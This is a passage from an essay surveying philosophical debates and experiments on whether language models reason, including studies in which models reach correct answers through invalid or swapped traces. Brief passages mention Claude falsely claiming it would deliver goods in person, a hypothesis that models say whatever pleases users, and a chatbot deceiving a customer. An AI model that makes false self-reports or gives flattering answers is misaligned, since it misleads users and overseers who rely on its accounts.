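For example, suppose a model says 391 isn't prime, and its trace lists one small divisor after another until it reaches 17 × 23 = 391. Someone who says the model reasoned its way to this answer will expect it to work out that 437, which is 19 × 23, isn't prime either. They are also distinguishing it from a model that recalls the factors of 391 from its training text.

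The word also helps people criticise individual steps. Suppose the trace includes the line "the digits of 391 add up to 12, so it isn't divisible by 3". The digits add up to 13, and if they did add up to 12, the number would be divisible by 3. The two mistakes cancel out, so the conclusion is true, but the reasoning is still bad.

We can use other expressions for much of what we use "reason" for. To predict a model's performance, we can say that it can factor three-digit numbers it hasn't seen before. This is clumsier but more exact, and it doesn't encourage anyone to expect the model to succeed at legal arguments. Saying that the model reasons allows bolder predictions, which are useful when they come true.

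A test score isn't enough to separate derivation from recall. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) explains that correct final answers don't distinguish a system that reliably constructs correct steps from one that exploits shortcuts. To tell the two apart, researchers have to change the problems or look inside the model. They also need a name for what they are looking for, but "derivation" would do, since logicians already use it for formal proofs without implying that anyone thought of them.

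Criticising steps is the easiest job for a replacement to take over. *Measuring AI Reasoning* recommends mechanical checks wherever possible, such as verifying the arithmetic, running a proof checker, or replaying the actions of a model that uses software tools. A proof checker gives the same result whoever wrote the proof. Mechanical checks are rarely available in law or ethics, but we can still criticise an argument because its conclusion doesn't follow from its premises, and this doesn't require a view about the mind of whoever produced it.

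We need to keep the distinction between a right answer and good steps, because language models tend to lose it. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) studied models as they judged worked solutions, some of which reached a correct answer by invalid reasoning. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from a model's internal activity whether a solution's reasoning was valid. The probe could detect a signal of validity, but the signal was wrong for some of the solutions that reached a correct answer by invalid reasoning. As the model worked through its evaluation, the signal tended to shift towards reflecting whether the final answer was right.

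So the second premise looks weaker than it did at first. No single expression can replace "reasoning" in all its uses, but different expressions can replace it in different uses. We would lose mainly convenience, along with the general predictions.

### Is no theory better than a false one?

Subbarao Kambhampati's research group, which wants to call traces "intermediate tokens", also has a reason to reject the third premise. According to The Decoder's *Researchers say AI's "chains of thought" are not signs of human-like reasoning*, the group thinks that treating traces as human-like reasoning is misleading and could harm AI research. They compare it to a "cargo cult", in which people copy the outward form of something but lack what makes it work. If they are right, a neutral label is an improvement even though it explains nothing.

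This is sometimes good advice. A nurse would be better off with no thermometer than with one that always shows 37°C, because that one would hide every fever. But a thermometer that is usually right to within half a degree is worth keeping until a better one arrives. So the group's reply depends on how often the word "reasoning" leads people to false expectations.

Whether "intermediate tokens" is a better label than "reasoning" probably depends on the expectation. Someone who hears that a model reasoned may expect it to solve similar problems, and may also expect the trace to show how it got its answer. "Intermediate tokens" discourages both expectations. The second is much less safe, but the first is often correct for current models. The label is therefore a good name for the text, but it doesn't help with any of the three jobs.

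### Goals and models in place of desires and beliefs

Chalmers (2025) offers the most developed candidate for a replacement in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. A propositional attitude is a mental state, such as a belief or a desire, that combines an attitude with a proposition. Chalmers thinks we need both parts to understand an AI system. If researchers find that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a model, they can't tell whether it represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if they know the proposition is "kill humans", they still need to know whether the model has this as a goal or is only predicting that somebody else will kill humans.

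Chalmers accepts the Churchlands' point that "belief" and "desire" are crude terms. He proposes generalized propositional attitudes, which keep the basic structure of beliefs and desires but don't require a mind. A thermostat has one when it represents the temperature as 60 degrees, and another when it has the goal of 70. For AI systems, "model", "goal" and "probability" can replace "belief", "desire" and "degree of belief", and researchers can refine these categories as they learn more.

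His long-term aim is a thought logger, a program that would list an AI system's most important attitudes over time. A log for a chess program might show the goal of winning, then a judgement with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move. An extended version, reason logging, would also record when one attitude played a substantial role in producing another.

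For the model that factored 391, such a log might contain the judgement that 17 × 23 = 391 and a link from that judgement to the judgement that 391 isn't prime. The link would show that the model hadn't simply recalled the second judgement. A logician could check whether the first supports the second, and the model's goals and judgements would help predict what it does next. If someone could build reason logging, it could therefore do all three jobs.

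Nobody can yet produce a log of a model's attitudes, such as its beliefs and goals, and Chalmers expects the project to take decades. Existing methods each do part of it. Researchers trained a model on the board game Othello and used probes to read the state of the board from its internal activity. When they changed the activity to represent one square as white instead of black, the model chose moves that suited the altered board. But most probes test for one proposition at a time, and researchers need to know in advance whether that proposition is true. It also isn't clear how to extend probes to goals. Chalmers warns that a chain of thought, though already in sentences, can be inaccurate and leave out important attitudes.

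Chalmers also considers whether we need any of this, since in principle the algorithm alone explains everything an AI system does. He agrees that algorithmic explanations will often predict better. But they may be too complicated for people to follow, they don't give the system's reasons, and they can miss patterns that different systems share. This is close to a replacement-first argument for keeping something like belief, though he doesn't apply it to the word "reasoning".

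Friedman and Duede doubt that looking inside a model can show which attitudes it has. Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it, where accepting it means treating it as settled when deciding how to act. A hiker may believe that an old bridge is safe but accept that it isn't, because a fall would be fatal. If the drop were only half a metre, the same hiker would walk across. Beliefs respond to evidence, while acceptance also depends on what is at stake. A probe that detects whether a model treats a statement as true could be detecting either.

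It is also unclear whether such a probe detects truth. It might instead detect what experts widely believe, which would match the labels almost as well. Friedman and Duede want researchers to test how models behave when the evidence and the stakes change, and to use internal methods alongside those tests.

Their criticism is serious for prediction, because a log that confused belief with acceptance would give wrong predictions whenever the stakes changed. But it is a stronger objection to particular methods than to the categories. The test with changing stakes can help show which attitude a model has, and Chalmers could add acceptance to the list.

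Churchland's objection would go deeper. He allowed that the right account of thinking might be abstract and functional, but expected it to resemble folk psychology about as much as modern chemistry resembles alchemy. Chalmers expects something like goals and models to survive. It may be unclear what would show that either of them was right. Stephen Stich, who once argued against belief, later decided that there is no principled way to say how wrong a theory must be before we should conclude that the things it describes don't exist. If Stich is right, "beliefs exist, but they are generalized attitudes" and "beliefs don't exist, but generalized attitudes do" might describe the same discovery.

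### Reasoning as exact rule-following

Lawrence and Maasch (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning Zombies*, would keep the word "reasoning" but define it more strictly. They complain that researchers often claim to measure reasoning without defining it, and then treat correct answers as proof of it. They use the term "reasoning zombie" for a system that produces reasoning-like output without a valid process behind it.

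In their definition, a reasoner's state at step t has three parts: its beliefs Bₜ, its evidence Eₜ and its set of rules Rₜ. Each new set of beliefs has to come from applying one of the rules:

Bₜ₊₁ = r(Bₜ, Eₜ₊₁), where r is a rule in Rₜ

The rules can also change, so a system can learn them from data. A step is valid if it results from applying a rule exactly, and a rule that the system follows only approximately or some of the time doesn't count. For a step to be sound as well, the beliefs, evidence and rules behind it must be true. Lawrence and Maasch advise researchers and marketing departments not to call invalid processes "reasoning".

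The definition is less demanding than it sounds. Under it, a system that picks its rules at random can reason validly. So can a program that answers "4" to every question, as Lawrence and Maasch point out, though they add that this reasoning wouldn't be useful. They also say that a program reasons if it predicts each word from the one before, using only word counts from a body of text.

If that program reasons, it's hard to see why a language model doesn't. The computer running the model also exactly follows a fixed procedure that turns a context into probabilities and then picks a token. But if we take the model's rule to be "from 'if p then q' and p, conclude q", a model that sometimes gets this wrong doesn't reason validly. So the answer depends on which rule we say the model is following, which is what Kripke's problem was about.

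Lawrence and Maasch leave it to researchers to specify the rules for each case. Their definition works well for assessing steps once somebody has written down the rules, as in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs, where the rules are public and the computer verifies every step. It works much less well for separating derivation from recall, because looking up an answer in a table is also a rule that a machine can apply exactly. Block's imaginary machine, which holds conversations by looking up stored replies, would count as reasoning. And if the program that always says "4" reasons too, we learn very little about what a system can do from hearing that it reasons.

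In a later presentation, *What is AI reasoning?* (2026), Lawrence and Maasch say they see no justification for reinventing the concept of reasoning for generative AI. They want one definition that covers older logic-based programs as well as neural networks. They therefore propose to keep the word and repair its definition, and an eliminativist would have to show that this repair fails.

### Does the eliminativist have to reason?

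People often object that eliminativism defeats itself. To assert something sincerely, you have to believe it, so anyone who sincerely asserts that there are no beliefs has at least one. The same objection seems to apply to eliminativism about reasoning, since an eliminativist draws a conclusion from premises and asks other people to do the same.

This objection matters only for global eliminativism, which would stop using the word "reason" for humans too. Someone who rejects the word only for language models can consistently rely on their own reasoning, because they don't doubt that people reason.

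Churchland replies that the objection begs the question by assuming that a sentence has meaning only if it expresses a belief, which is part of the theory he wants to replace. He borrows a comparison from Patricia Churchland about people in the seventeenth century who held that a "vital spirit" makes living things alive. They could have argued that anyone who doubted this must be wrong, because without a vital spirit the doubter would be dead and the doubter's words would mean nothing. That argument plainly fails, because it assumes the theory of life that the doubter rejects.

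In a more careful version of the objection, Paul Boghossian argues that the case against the content of beliefs works equally well against the content of sentences. An eliminativist would then have to say that some sentences about belief are false, while denying that any sentence has conditions under which it would be true or false. Michael Devitt and Georges Rey reply that an eliminativist could adopt a theory of language that doesn't rely on such conditions. They accept that such a theory would be hard to construct, but think this makes eliminativism implausible rather than incoherent.

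That seems right, and it turns the self-defeat objection into another demand for a replacement. Global eliminativists don't contradict themselves by arguing, but they still have to explain what they are doing when they argue. Churchland can keep part of the ordinary explanation, because he thinks logical relations between propositions are as objective as arithmetic, so an argument can be valid even if nobody has beliefs. He still needs to explain how people come to accept a conclusion *because* an argument for it is good, which is most of what we ordinarily mean by reasoning. He expected a mature neuroscience to supply new standards for good thinking, but he didn't have those standards himself.

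The comparison with vital spirit also suggests that we could keep the word "reasoning" even if our theory of reasoning turns out to be as wrong as that theory of life. Biologists gave up the spirit but went on calling things alive, much as astronomers kept the word "star" after giving up the celestial spheres.

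## Keeping the word: for conscious beings only, or for language models too

People who keep the word "reasoning" still have to decide what to apply it to. The philosopher Rebecca Lowe, in *Why we should be talking about zombie reasoning*, would reserve it for conscious beings. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, apply it to language models, along with "believes", "wants" and "plans". Both sides think the word is fine as it is, but they disagree about whether reasoning needs an inner life and how much we can learn about something by talking with it.

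### Zombie reasoning

Nvidia, which makes AI chips, has a glossary entry on AI reasoning that describes systems "evaluating various outcomes and selecting the best solution". Lowe thinks that AI systems neither evaluate nor select in the ordinary sense. They only produce the kind of output that a person who did those things would produce. The argument is short:

1. Only something with phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be it, can reason in the ordinary sense.
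2. AI systems don't have phenomenal consciousness.
3. So AI systems don't reason in the ordinary sense.

Lowe gives little support for the claim that AI isn't conscious, beyond assuming that most people don't think AI is alive. Lowe uses examples to argue that reasoning needs consciousness. In one, an evil scientist takes away your self-awareness for five minutes and manipulates your brain into receiving and ordering signals, which leads to a neat set of conclusions. Lowe expects you to deny that you reasoned. In others, your leg jumps when a doctor taps your knee, or your hands turn the steering wheel while your mind is elsewhere.

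The scientist example changes two things at once: you lose your self-awareness, and somebody else takes control of your brain. Suppose instead that the scientist only switches off your awareness while you are working out whether you can afford a bigger flat. Your brain carries on without interference, and five minutes later you come round with the right answer and can explain it. It's much less obvious in this case that no reasoning took place. Lowe's version may seem so clear because the scientist, rather than you, worked out the answer.

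The knee and the steering wheel are also quite different from each other. A tap makes the leg jump whatever the patient knows, but an inattentive driver turns left because the road does, and would turn right if the road did. (The driver is also conscious, and presumably sees the road.)

Psychologists have some evidence of inference without awareness, such as the experiment Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite, in which people saw a premise too briefly to notice it. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, adds that psychologists routinely study unconscious language processing, attitudes and motives. They can often classify a mental state without deciding whether it is conscious.

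Lowe could reply that these people are all conscious beings, even if they aren't conscious of the inference. But you are still a conscious being in that sense while the scientist has your awareness switched off, so the example would no longer show that you weren't reasoning. If each piece of reasoning has to be conscious, the example does show this, but then much of what psychologists call inference in people is zombie reasoning too.

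### Can a public word require something private?

In a comment under the essay, a reader objects that ordinary words need public criteria. We learn to use "reasoning" from what people say and do. If the word required private experience, nobody could check whether it applied to anyone else. For all you know, your colleagues are zombies, with no conscious experience, yet you are right to say that they reason.

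This objection is too hasty. Pain is private too, and people learn the word "pain" from injuries and groans, so public signs can be evidence of something private. But Lowe still has to explain why the signs we rely on with people don't count when a language model produces them. One decent explanation is that other people have brains like yours and learned to talk much as you did, while developers trained the model on text that conscious people had written, so the same words from a model are weaker evidence of an inner life.

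Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap* (2026), proposes a test for people who accept that a system performs well but deny that the performance counts. They should say in advance what measurable evidence would change their minds, and accept the same evidence from a human or an animal. Gilestro, who studies insects, thinks that sceptics about insect minds often fail this test. For example, bumblebees watched another bee roll a ball to a target for a reward. They then rolled the closest ball rather than the one they had seen move, but sceptics still attribute such behaviour to reflex.

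Gilestro writes about intelligence and sets consciousness aside, so Lowe could agree that models are intelligent. But Lowe doesn't say what would show that a machine had an inner life.

### From one answer to a whole mind

Cappelen and Dever also leave consciousness out, partly because they doubt that the word refers to a single thing. They are therefore more sceptical about "conscious" than about "reason", the reverse of Lowe's position.

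They start from what anyone can observe in a conversation. Someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, and it understands the question and answers it. If it says that John McDowell wrote *The Varieties of Reference*, and the user points out that the author was Gareth Evans, it acknowledges the mistake and corrects its answer. Cappelen and Dever then rely on links between mental abilities, which they call the holistic network:

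- Anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows something also believes it.
- Anything that answers a question performs an action, and anything that acts has intentions, and so has goals.
- Anything that can choose actions to reach its goals, and choose answers to suit questions, can reason.

They conclude that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, a claim they call the Whole Hog Thesis.

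Cappelen and Dever present the links as evidence, not as definitions. If we see Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we have strong evidence that Jones is the murderer, though Jones could be innocent. Similarly, they accept that something like Block's imaginary machine could hold a conversation without having a mind, but don't think this weakens the evidence about ChatGPT.

Someone might accept that a model answers questions but deny that it knows anything. Cappelen and Dever reply that teachers set tests because correct answers reveal knowledge. If a model's correct answers didn't reveal knowledge, they say, each one would look like an unexplained fluke and we couldn't rely on the next. But there are other explanations for reliable answers. A calculator's correct answers aren't flukes, yet few people think it knows arithmetic.

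### What counts as answering?

"Answer" has two senses. In a thin sense, anything that gives the right output for a question answers it. In a thicker sense, answering means telling somebody something. ChatGPT obviously answers questions in the thin sense, but so does a calculator, and it doesn't follow that either has intentions. Answering in the thick sense does require intentions, but a sceptic won't agree that we can simply see a model do it. Nor can Cappelen and Dever infer intentions from the fact that the output has meaning, since words can mean something nobody intended, as in a slip of the tongue.

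Cappelen and Dever defend the thick reading by arguing that people are good at detecting minds. Hardly anyone thinks a refrigerator has thoughts or that a neighbour has none, and Cappelen and Dever would put our accuracy at well over 99%. They don't think ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot, is much of a counterexample. In one transcript, a company vice-president mistook it for a person but typed "this is ridiculous" after four replies.

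But people built up this record on easy cases. Until recently, anything that could hold a long conversation was a human being, so nobody had to tell fluent speakers with minds from fluent speakers without them. A cashier who has never accepted a forged banknote hasn't shown much skill if no forgeries were in circulation. Cappelen and Dever anticipate a similar objection and reply that we readily credit fictional creatures with minds, however strange their bodies. That suggests we aren't just looking for a human body. But authors decide what their characters think, so fiction can't show whether we would be right about a real case.

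People also disagree about where to begin. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) advises people tempted to say that a model "knows" or "thinks" to keep reminding themselves how these systems work. Cappelen and Dever think we should look at what models do before considering theories or mechanisms. Biologists could identify frogs long before they had a theory of what makes something a frog, and anyone watching a robot can see that it walks. Lowe would presumably agree about walking but deny that we can see reasoning in the same way.

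Even if each link is good evidence, the whole chain is weaker than any one link. If four links each had an independent 90% probability of holding, the probability that all four held would be about 66%. Cappelen and Dever would deny that the links are independent, because they think the links support each other. For example, it's easier to credit something with beliefs if it acts, and with actions if it can give reasons. But links that support each other can also fail together, as these would if we were wrong that the model answers questions in the thick sense.

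### The intentional stance

On Daniel Dennett's account of belief, we can attribute beliefs to a system without detecting anything inside it. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, which is how we know, without opening an alarm clock, when it will ring. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will do what serves those wants.

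For Dennett, anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail really is a believer. This includes people, most animals and chess computers. Someone playing against a chess computer has to think about what it wants and what it has noticed. Dennett insists that beliefs are objective, though we can find them only by using the strategy.

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, tried the strategy on an early version of ChatGPT by asking where the novelist Balzac was married. It answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine, and also said that Balzac wasn't in Rome that day and that the bride was in Berdychiv too. Frankish then asked where Sally should go if her favourite author is Balzac and she wants to visit the town where her favourite author was married. It said Berdychiv. Frankish thinks nobody could have predicted all these answers without attributing to the model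 the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv. The answer about Sally also combines that belief with information in the question, which counts as a small inference on the less demanding accounts.

Frankish is much less willing to attribute desires to chatbots. Dennett's strategy is to attribute the desires a system ought to have, given its needs, and a chatbot has no needs that it could meet by informing or advising anyone. Frankish therefore attributes only one basic desire to it, to play the "chat game", in which the player has to produce replies that are cooperative by the standards of human conversation. On this view, a chess computer similarly wants only to play chess, and language models don't assert, advise or warn. Frankish calls the models "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt" ("conative" means to do with wanting).

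If Frankish is right, Cappelen and Dever's argument fails at the step from answering to intentions. On this view, the model acts and has an intention, but it intends to make a good move in the game, not to tell anyone where Balzac was married. It could still count as reasoning, since it chooses its replies in the light of what it believes and wants, though it would have only one, rather empty, goal.

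### Agents and unstable answers

Frankish credits people with more desires because their words are part of a wider range of behaviour. By that standard, we may also have reason to credit more desires to a system that does more than chat. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), discuss coding agents, which break a task into parts, write the code, run tests and change the plan when a test fails. It is natural to say that such an agent wants to meet the user's specification and believes the code has a bug.

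Goldstein and Levinstein think it is an open question whether language models have beliefs and desires, but they are confident that models represent the world. They argue that models meet five conditions philosophers have proposed for representation, including that a system's internal states carry information and affect what it does. One piece of evidence comes from a model that learned the board game Othello. Researchers left one of the game's four possible opening moves out of its training, and the model played just as well after that move as after the others.

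Their doubts are about action. An agent's goals come from the user, its training and prompts may conflict, and many agents begin each session with no memory of the last. The source of the goals doesn't seem decisive, since an employee's goals at work also come from other people. Lack of memory is a matter of degree, because some systems now keep information about a user between conversations.

Instability in models' answers is a bigger problem, and Goldstein and Levinstein call it potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. In another of Frankish's trials, ChatGPT answered that Balzac was married in Paris. Cappelen and Dever rightly point out that poor performance doesn't show that a model has no mind, since children make things up and still have minds. But if a model answers "Berdychiv" in one conversation and "Paris" in another, it's unclear which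 it believes.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. One is that each conversation involves a separate agent, so one agent believed the answer was Berdychiv and another believed it was Paris. The other is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe. The second reply would be awkward for Cappelen and Dever, because if a system says whatever pleases people, its answers are poor evidence of what it knows. The first suits them better. It requires each agent to be stable throughout a conversation, which researchers could test by asking the same question in different ways within that conversation.

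Goldstein and Levinstein also mention, but do not pursue, the possibility that there is no fact about how our concepts apply to language models. They suggest that in that case it might be better to ask how we should redesign the concepts.

### Explaining the appearances away

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) calls people inflationists if they accept at least some mental descriptions of language models and deflationists if they reject them all. The paper examines two ways deflationists try to debunk such descriptions.

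One way to test whether a model reasons is to look for failures. If a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, the tutor should suspect that the student memorised the answers. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this kind of argument in principle, but a failure can have other causes. A model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" may have received the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", and so had no direct access to the letters. People also make predictable mistakes, which doesn't show that they can't reason. For example, many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's.

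The other approach is to argue from where the behaviour came from, for example that a model doesn't reason because developers trained it to predict text. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this works only if training and reasoning are competing explanations of what the model does, and training is the better one. Often they don't compete, just as nerve signals in your arm and your wanting the salt can both explain why you reached for it. The explanation from training also fits any output, so it predicts very little. If we say instead that a model can work out what people believe, we expect it to solve new problems about people's beliefs, and we can test whether it does.

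This argument from origins does work well against a model's reports of its own feelings. The training text is full of people describing their feelings, so a model would probably produce similar descriptions whether or not it felt anything. Shevlin gives an example of how unreliable models' claims about themselves can be. When Anthropic had Claude run a vending-machine business, it said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

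So Lowe can reasonably dismiss a chatbot's statement that it is conscious. Doing so removes a piece of evidence for consciousness but doesn't show that the chatbot lacks it. It also doesn't discredit a model's inferences, because we can check whether a conclusion follows without relying on the model's statements about itself.

### How much does the word demand?

Grzankowski and colleagues call their position modest inflationism. On this view, we can attribute knowledge, beliefs and desires to language models, provided we understand these in an undemanding way. Their example is "F-belief", named after the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A system has an F-belief if it has an internal state that represents something as being so and has the effects that beliefs usually have. Human beliefs may involve more, such as emotion and self-awareness, but they think F-belief is still a real mental state.

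They are more cautious about more demanding states, such as consciousness, moral agency and "rational deliberation". A modest inflationist could therefore say that a model draws conclusions from its F-beliefs and still doubt that it deliberates. That would grant part of what Lowe asks for, since Lowe describes reasoning as reflecting on things and weighing them in our minds.

Shevlin makes a similar distinction between deep and shallow concepts. Some people report having no mental images, yet they do well on tasks that most people solve by picturing an object and rotating it. We say that they manage without mental imagery, not that they have a different kind of it, so "mental imagery" is a deep concept, one that depends on how a task is done. "Belief" is shallower, because we usually attribute beliefs from long-term patterns in someone's behaviour.

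Lowe treats "reasoning" as deep, and Cappelen and Dever treat it as shallow. Suppose a person reliably solved logic puzzles but had no experience of thinking them through, and the answers just came to mind. Some people would say that this person reasons unconsciously, and others would call it intuition and keep "reasoning" for people who experience thinking a puzzle through. If competent speakers would disagree about that case, ordinary usage doesn't clearly support either side.

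Shevlin considers three views of language models: as mindless machines, as mere role-players, and as minimal cognitive agents. The role-play view lets us talk about a chatbot's beliefs as we talk about a fictional character's, without taking them to be real. Shevlin finds this unsatisfying because a stage character's actions make sense only thanks to an actor or author who has real beliefs and intentions. If there is nothing comparable behind the chatbot, the role-play view doesn't explain why treating it as a character works so well.

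Shevlin therefore takes the idea of minimal agents seriously and suggests treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions. A person's political conviction may last for decades and arouse strong feelings, while their belief about where they left their glasses does neither. A language model's belief-like states cover a huge range of subjects, but those it forms in conversation often disappear when the conversation ends. We could describe reasoning in the same way, by how general, reliable and reflective it is.

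### Blame and moral status

Lowe thinks the word matters partly because of its connection with blame. If you reason about whether to kill someone and then act on that reasoning, you are a candidate for blame in a way that something incapable of reasoning could never be. But as the reader who commented on the essay points out, children respond to reasons and we still blame them less than adults. So deciding that models reason wouldn't mean we could blame them. Using the word is still risky in practice, because a customer who hears that "the AI reasoned that your claim should be refused" may blame the software and forget the insurance company that chose to use it.

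Lowe also says that reasoning has crucial implications for how we should treat AI. But reasoning seems to be the wrong test for whether something can be wronged. A newborn baby can suffer long before it can reason. If models can't be wronged, that is more plausibly because they feel nothing, and we can say so whether or not we also say that they reason. The commenter suggests calling what Lowe means "conscious reasoning", which would mark the same distinction without settling whether the word "reasoning" should be kept for conscious beings.

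Cappelen and Dever leave ethics for later work, though they expect their conclusion to have massive moral implications. They suggest others could extend their network to emotions and to the idea that things can go better or worse for a model. Someone would have to defend those further links, and it isn't obvious that a system with goals but no feelings can be harmed.

Desires may provide such a link. Goldstein and Levinstein note that, on one important view, we harm something when we frustrate its desires, though they add that consciousness may be needed too. Frankish's account makes consciousness seem necessary. If a chatbot's only desire is to play the chat game, we frustrate that desire whenever we stop typing, and hardly anyone would call that a harm. If each conversation involves a separate agent, closing the window might even end that agent's existence.

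Grzankowski and colleagues' position has no such consequences, because F-beliefs don't amount to consciousness or moral agency. Shevlin concentrates on more immediate problems, such as how a court could decide whether a chatbot deliberately deceived a customer. Shevlin thinks the court could look for stable patterns in the chatbot's behaviour, without needing a theory of consciousness. Shevlin also suggests that developers should stop models from claiming mental states they probably lack, such as dread, though a chatbot could still say that it believes it will rain.

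## Experiments that alter or remove the written chain of thought

Whether or not the word "reasoning" fits language models, companies also use it for the trace a model writes before its answer. Researchers can test whether this text affects the answer by deleting it, altering it or replacing it with something else.

In *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens...* (2025; presented at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues use such experiments to support their case against describing traces as reasoning or thinking. They think these terms give people false confidence in the answers and mislead researchers, for example into treating a longer trace as a sign of harder thinking.

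Their claim is narrower than the subtitle suggests. They set aside whether traces resemble human reasoning and ask whether a trace leads to its answer in any logical way. They accept that a trace can be meaningful to people but deny that it has to be. They also exempt requests to outside software, such as a search engine, because the software must be able to process them.

### Mazes with the wrong traces

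Ordinary traces are hard to check because they are pages long and written in ambiguous English. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) therefore trained small models from scratch on a task where a program can check every step. The model receives a map of a 30-by-30 maze and has to output a path from start to goal.

The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells to explore and gives each one a score:

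f = g + h

Here g is the number of moves from the start, and h is the number of rows plus the number of columns between the cell and the goal. A cell that is 4 moves from the start, and 3 columns and 2 rows from the goal, scores 4 + 5 = 9. The algorithm always explores the cell with the lowest score next. It prints a line whenever it adds a cell to the list or finishes with one, and these lines make up the trace. A program can replay the trace and flag mistakes, such as a move into a wall.

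One model learned from 500,000 mazes with correct traces. It found a correct path through 79.9% of new mazes of the same type, and 2.3% of those correct paths followed an invalid trace. For a second model, trained on cave-like mazes, the figures were 56.2% and 18.9%. Another test used mazes that needed longer searches than any in training. In the hardest group, 16.2% of the paths were correct, and almost half of those followed an invalid trace. But the standard is strict, because a correct trace for one of these mazes has more than 4,000 tokens and a single error makes all of it invalid.

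The researchers then shuffled the traces among the training mazes. Each maze still came with its own correct path, but the trace recorded a search through some other maze. Models trained on this data never wrote a valid trace. They also tried the same three kinds of training on Qwen3-8B, a much larger model that had already learned from general text. This table gives the share of correct paths, on the type of maze used in training and on a type with longer corridors:

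| Training data | Small model, same type | Small model, new type | Qwen3-8B, same type | Qwen3-8B, new type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Correct traces and paths | 79.9% | 54.0% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Swapped traces and paths | 83.3% | 52.6% | 98.0% | 76.6% |

The small model's results are remarkable. Traces from the wrong maze helped it about as much as traces from the right one, and both helped enormously. Valmeekam and colleagues describe the Qwen results as largely consistent with this, but the table doesn't really bear that out. Swapped traces gave Qwen no advantage over having no traces, while correct traces helped it a good deal on the new type of maze. (Its results on cave-like mazes were mixed. On one type, Qwen did best with no traces and worst with swapped ones. On another, it solved 6% of the mazes after training on correct traces and less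 than 1% otherwise.)

Further training that rewarded correct paths made the models' answers more accurate but did not make their traces more valid. The small model with swapped traces improved from 83.3% to 99.5% accuracy without writing any valid traces. The model trained on correct traces of cave-like mazes improved from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

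Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a trace works as a "prompt augmentation", extra text that makes a correct answer more likely whether or not a person can understand it. In the Quanta Magazine essay, Kambhampati compares this to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory. Results from ordinary mathematics are consistent with this. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that training on a language model's flawed traces can work better than training on correct traces written by people. It suggests that a model learns more easily from text close to what it would have written itself.

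### Longer problems need the right steps

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, including Kambhampati, repeated the swap with arithmetic word problems. A typical problem is to work out the number of organs in a salt marsh, given facts about its manatees and their organs. A program generates the problems, so it can check whether each step uses the right quantities.

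Models trained on correct traces for problems of up to 15 operations solved nearly every test problem of the lengths seen in training. On the hardest test problems, which took 23 operations, they solved 58%, and 31.6% of those correct answers had invalid traces. In more than half of the invalid traces, the form and arithmetic were correct but a step used the wrong quantity. Some of these errors may be harmless, because a step fails the check even if the wrong quantity has the same value as the right one.

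The accuracy of models trained on swapped traces fell steeply as the number of operations rose, although their average of about 82% on problems of familiar length resembles the maze result. They solved nearly all problems with up to four operations, 30% of those with eleven and 20% of those with fifteen. At 23 operations they solved about 17%, barely more than the 15% they would have got by always answering zero. The result was the same when the researchers gave each problem a swapped trace with the same number of operations, so matching the length did not make up for the wrong content.

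Lightly scrambling the training traces did not hurt the models' performance. They still solved 60% of the hardest problems, although none of their traces passed the check. With heavier scrambling, the share solved fell to 28%. A lightly scrambled trace presumably still contains most of the right quantities, so an invalid trace can contain a lot of useful information.

It isn't clear why swapped traces helped so much with mazes and so little with long arithmetic problems. Perhaps the network can work on many parts of a maze at once, while each arithmetic step needs the result of an earlier one. Experiments with meaningless text suggest that this difference matters.

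### Dots in place of steps

*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) distinguishes two explanations of why written steps improve answers. The model may use the content of the steps, such as an intermediate total, or the extra tokens may simply give the network more computation before it answers. Its own evidence favours the first explanation, but a row of dots, which has no content, sometimes improves answers too.

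Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) gave the first clear demonstration, in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, that a row of dots before the answer can make a language model more accurate. They trained a tiny model, with 34 million weights, on a puzzle called 3SUM. In a simple version, the model gets a list of two-digit entries and has to output whether any three of them have digits that add up to a multiple of 10 in each column. The entries 10, 73 and 27 qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. On lists of twelve entries, the model scored 66%, close to chance, when it had to answer immediately, and 100% when the dots came first.

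Dots can help with this puzzle because it splits into independent parts. At each dot, the network can add up one pair of entries, and a later layer can look for a third entry that completes the sum.

But the model learned to do this only with special training. Half of its training examples had dots, and the other half had written steps that divided the puzzle into independent parts. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, the dots gave it no advantage. The dots also didn't usually help when the written steps in training depended on one another, as steps in human reasoning tend to. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, didn't benefit from dots either.

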